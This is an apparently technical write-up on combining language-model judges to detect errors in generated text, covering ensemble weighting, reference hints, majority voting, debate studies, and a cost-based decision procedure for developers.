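Schwartz's eye-be-am system averaged the probabilities of two very different models, giving a weight of 0.8 to a fine-tuned classifier with 4 billion parameters and 0.2 to a judge with about 400 billion.

| | Correlation, validation data | Correlation, hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 0.467 | 0.454 |
| Large judge | 0.287 | 0.355 |
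| Both combined | 0.470 | 0.485 |

Schwartz explains the difference with the ambiguity decomposition, a result from 1994 about averaging predictions. If the models predict f₁, f₂ and so on with weights w that add up to 1, their combined prediction is F and the true value is y, then

(F − y)² = Σ w(f − y)² − Σ w(f − F)²

The squared error of the combination equals the models' average squared error minus their disagreement. Suppose two of three annotators marked "city funding", so the true value is 0.67, and two equally weighted models give 0.9 and 0.3. Their average squared error is 0.095 and their disagreement is 0.090. The combined prediction of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.005, because one model was too high and the other too low.

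The combination is never worse than the average of its members, but it can be worse than the best one. It beats the best member only when the members' disagreement is larger than the gap between their average error and the best member's error. On the validation data, the large judge scored no better than a system that marks nothing. It disagreed with the small classifier on about 30% of tokens, but its errors apparently cancelled the benefit of that disagreement. The large judge did much better on the hidden test, where the combination scored 0.031 higher than the small classifier.

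This explanation is only an analogy, because the formula applies to squared error and the competition used a rank correlation. Schwartz thinks the judge did better on the hidden test because the test's annotations were cleaner. Another possible reason is that people wrote about a third of the test responses. The training data contained no human-written responses, which may have favored a judge without task-specific training. A developer who looked only at the validation scores would have dropped a useful ensemble.

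*SKstars at SHROOM-Visions* (Athar, Ahsan and Jung, 2026) used agreement between models to set the confidence of spans, not to choose them. A 72-billion-parameter model marked the spans without training for the task. If a span overlapped enough with one from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, the system raised its confidence from 0.33 to 0.67. The system discarded spans that only the smaller model had found. A final step adjusted the confidence values to match their frequencies in the training data.

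The agreement rule addressed a real problem, because the large model had given 98.8% of its spans full confidence and the small one had given 93.9% of its spans the lowest confidence value. But the system could not flag errors that the large model had missed, a weakness it shared with the Mu-SHROOM system in which three models rated a fourth one's spans. The large model marked an average of 1.4 spans per response and the small one 2.4, compared with 4.5 in the training annotations. SKstars entered only the English track and came 18th, with an IoU of 0.315. Athar and colleagues didn't report separate test scores for the two models, so the effect of the agreement rule is unknown.

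### What a vote cannot supply

Combining votes from separate judges can remove one judge's false alarm or settle where a marked span ends. If an output has "430 patients" where the source has 340, and three judges mark "430", "430 patients" and "430", a majority vote removes the extra word. But if all three miss the error, no rule for combining their votes will reveal it, while the hint "340 patients" might.

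In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how much a supplied fact can help a judge. Three small judges decided whether short factual claims were true, first from memory and then with a trusted reference in the prompt. The researchers made the false claims by changing a number or a name in true ones. The table compares several ways of using the same judges on the same claims. The last column gives the average number of judge calls per claim in the number set.

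| Rule | False numbers accepted | True claims accepted, number set | False names accepted | True claims accepted, name set | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, no reference | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% | 3.0 |
| Unanimity, no reference | 20.1% | 27.3% | 3.5% | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| Reference only if the judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 84.1% | 4.4 |
| Reference only if the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 63.9% | 4.5 |
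| Reference always | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3.0 |

Requiring a unanimous vote halved how many false numbers the judges accepted, but also how many true claims they accepted. Showing the reference removed every false acceptance. Showing it only when the judges disagreed corrected none of their unanimous mistakes, much as the verifier calling rule misses a model's most consistent errors.

Larger judges had the same problem. A panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the small panel. A majority of the larger panel accepted 44, but only 2 after the judges had read the abstracts of the relevant papers.

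These references were correct, and most of them directly contradicted the false claims, so the results are an upper limit on how much a model's hint could help. Zhou and Lin also tried a weak search method that often retrieved no relevant evidence. When the small panel saw the three sentences this method ranked highest for each scientific claim, its false acceptances still fell from 21.1% to 2.1%, but its acceptance of true claims also fell, from 59.5% to 32.6%. The judges seem to have rejected claims because evidence was missing, and any hint that leaves out true details carries the same risk.

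A correct reference can also distract a judge. On a set of false claims that contradicted themselves, the majority of judges accepted 1.3% without a reference and 13.8% with one. The judges probably compared each claim with the reference and paid less attention to whether the claim made sense.

The rule that shows a reference only for accepted claims avoids this, because it can turn an acceptance into a rejection but not the reverse. The equivalent for localization would be to let a hint add marks but never remove any. This would protect the blind judge's correct marks from a hint that repeats an error, but it would also keep existing false alarms, and a wrong hint could still add new ones.

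Better ways of weighting votes can't supply a fact that the judges lack. Kohli compared the panel's majority vote with its best single judge on four sets of items.

| Items | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better explanation, AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better answer, RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

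The stable methods among the more elaborate ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved, even though one of these methods used the correct labels to set the weights. An unstable method closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli's judges never saw the correct answers, although Shu cites the 11% as the effect of giving those answers to a panel. Neither figure measures the value of a hint, because both come from reweighting votes.

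### Evidence from direct comparisons

No published study seems to have both shown judges a second model's answer and combined the models' separate marks on the same outputs. In the UZH team's 2025 comparison, GPT-4o-mini, given five alternative answers in its prompt, marked errors better than a program that aligned tokens with such answers. However, GPT-4o-mini had written the answers itself.

Research on debate comes closer, because debating models see one another's verdicts. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how well small judges could tell whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct. The best three-judge vote was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge. In the debates, three judges each gave an independent verdict, then criticised one another's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds.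 Every debate did worse than its strongest member alone. The most accurate debate, between copies of one model, scored 0.77 points lower, and the best debate between different models scored 3.29 points lower. Giving an independent verdict first evidently didn't stop the judges from abandoning correct verdicts.

The juries and debates had different members, so the comparison isn't exact. The judges also had the correct answer in their prompts, so another judge's verdict couldn't add a fact they lacked. A hint that quotes the source might do better.

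Other studies support this conclusion. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that panels usually improve judging and debates often harm it. *Debate or Vote* (2025) concluded that simple majority voting accounts for most of the gains credited to debate in question answering. On seven question sets, voting alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.9%.

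Voting can discard a correct answer that only a minority of models gave. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) found that a majority vote among debating models was right 74.3% of the time, while picking the correct answer whenever any model gave it would have been right 84.3% of the time. When the models disagreed, the vote discarded a correct answer about a quarter of the time.

These results favour showing the judge facts it can check, such as "The source gives 340 patients". Another model's verdict, such as "Another judge found no errors", is better counted as a separate vote than included in the judge's prompt.

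### A decision procedure

The routes differ in how many model calls they require for each checked output.

| Route | Calls per output |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1 |
| Hint shown at once | 2: hint, verdict |
| Blind-first, then hint | 3: hint, blind verdict, hinted verdict |
| Blind-first, hint screened against three more models | 6 if the system discards the hint, 7 if the judge sees it |
| Two judges with combined marks | 2 |
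| Committee of five | 5 |

The number of calls for screening includes one to compare the hint with the other models' statements. An independent hint doesn't depend on the output being checked, so a developer who checks ten summaries of the same source needs to generate it only once. The calls also differ in how much compute they use. Schwartz's large judge used about 24 GPU-hours on the test set, while the small classifier used about 1.5.

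A developer could choose between the routes as follows:

1. **Complete the judge's prompt.** Give the judge the whole source if possible. If necessary information is still missing, adding more judges with the same gap won't help, but a hint from a model that has the information might.
2. **Prepare two annotated samples.** Include outputs without errors in their usual proportion. Use one sample to choose a route and the other to confirm the choice. SKstars' two models each had an IoU of about 0.51 on 50 development examples, far above the 0.315 that their combination scored on the test.
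3. **Find out who catches the missed errors.** Run the paired test, and have the second model mark the same outputs as a separate judge. If it marks most of the errors that the blind judge missed, combine the marks and tune the voting threshold. If neither model marks them separately but the hinted judge does, show the hint.
4. **Screen only if wrong hints do much of the damage.** Start with a program that checks quotations and numbers against the source. Consider a panel check only if the majority is usually right and the budget allows six or seven calls.
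5. **Compare routes at equal cost.** A blind-first hint takes three calls, so compare it with a vote among three judges and with three runs of the same judge.

For the last step, let G be the number of phrases that only the hinted judge gets right, and L the number that only the best alternative of equal cost gets right. Phrases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. If the phrases are roughly independent, the hint has a clear advantage only when

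G − L > 2 × √(G + L)

With 60 phrases against 30, the difference of 30 is above the threshold of about 19, so the hint is worth keeping. With 60 against 45, the difference of 15 is below the threshold of about 20, so the developer should drop the hint, or annotate more outputs if a gain of that size would matter. Whatever the overall gain, the developer should also drop the hint if it adds more false marks to error-free outputs than reviewers can handle.
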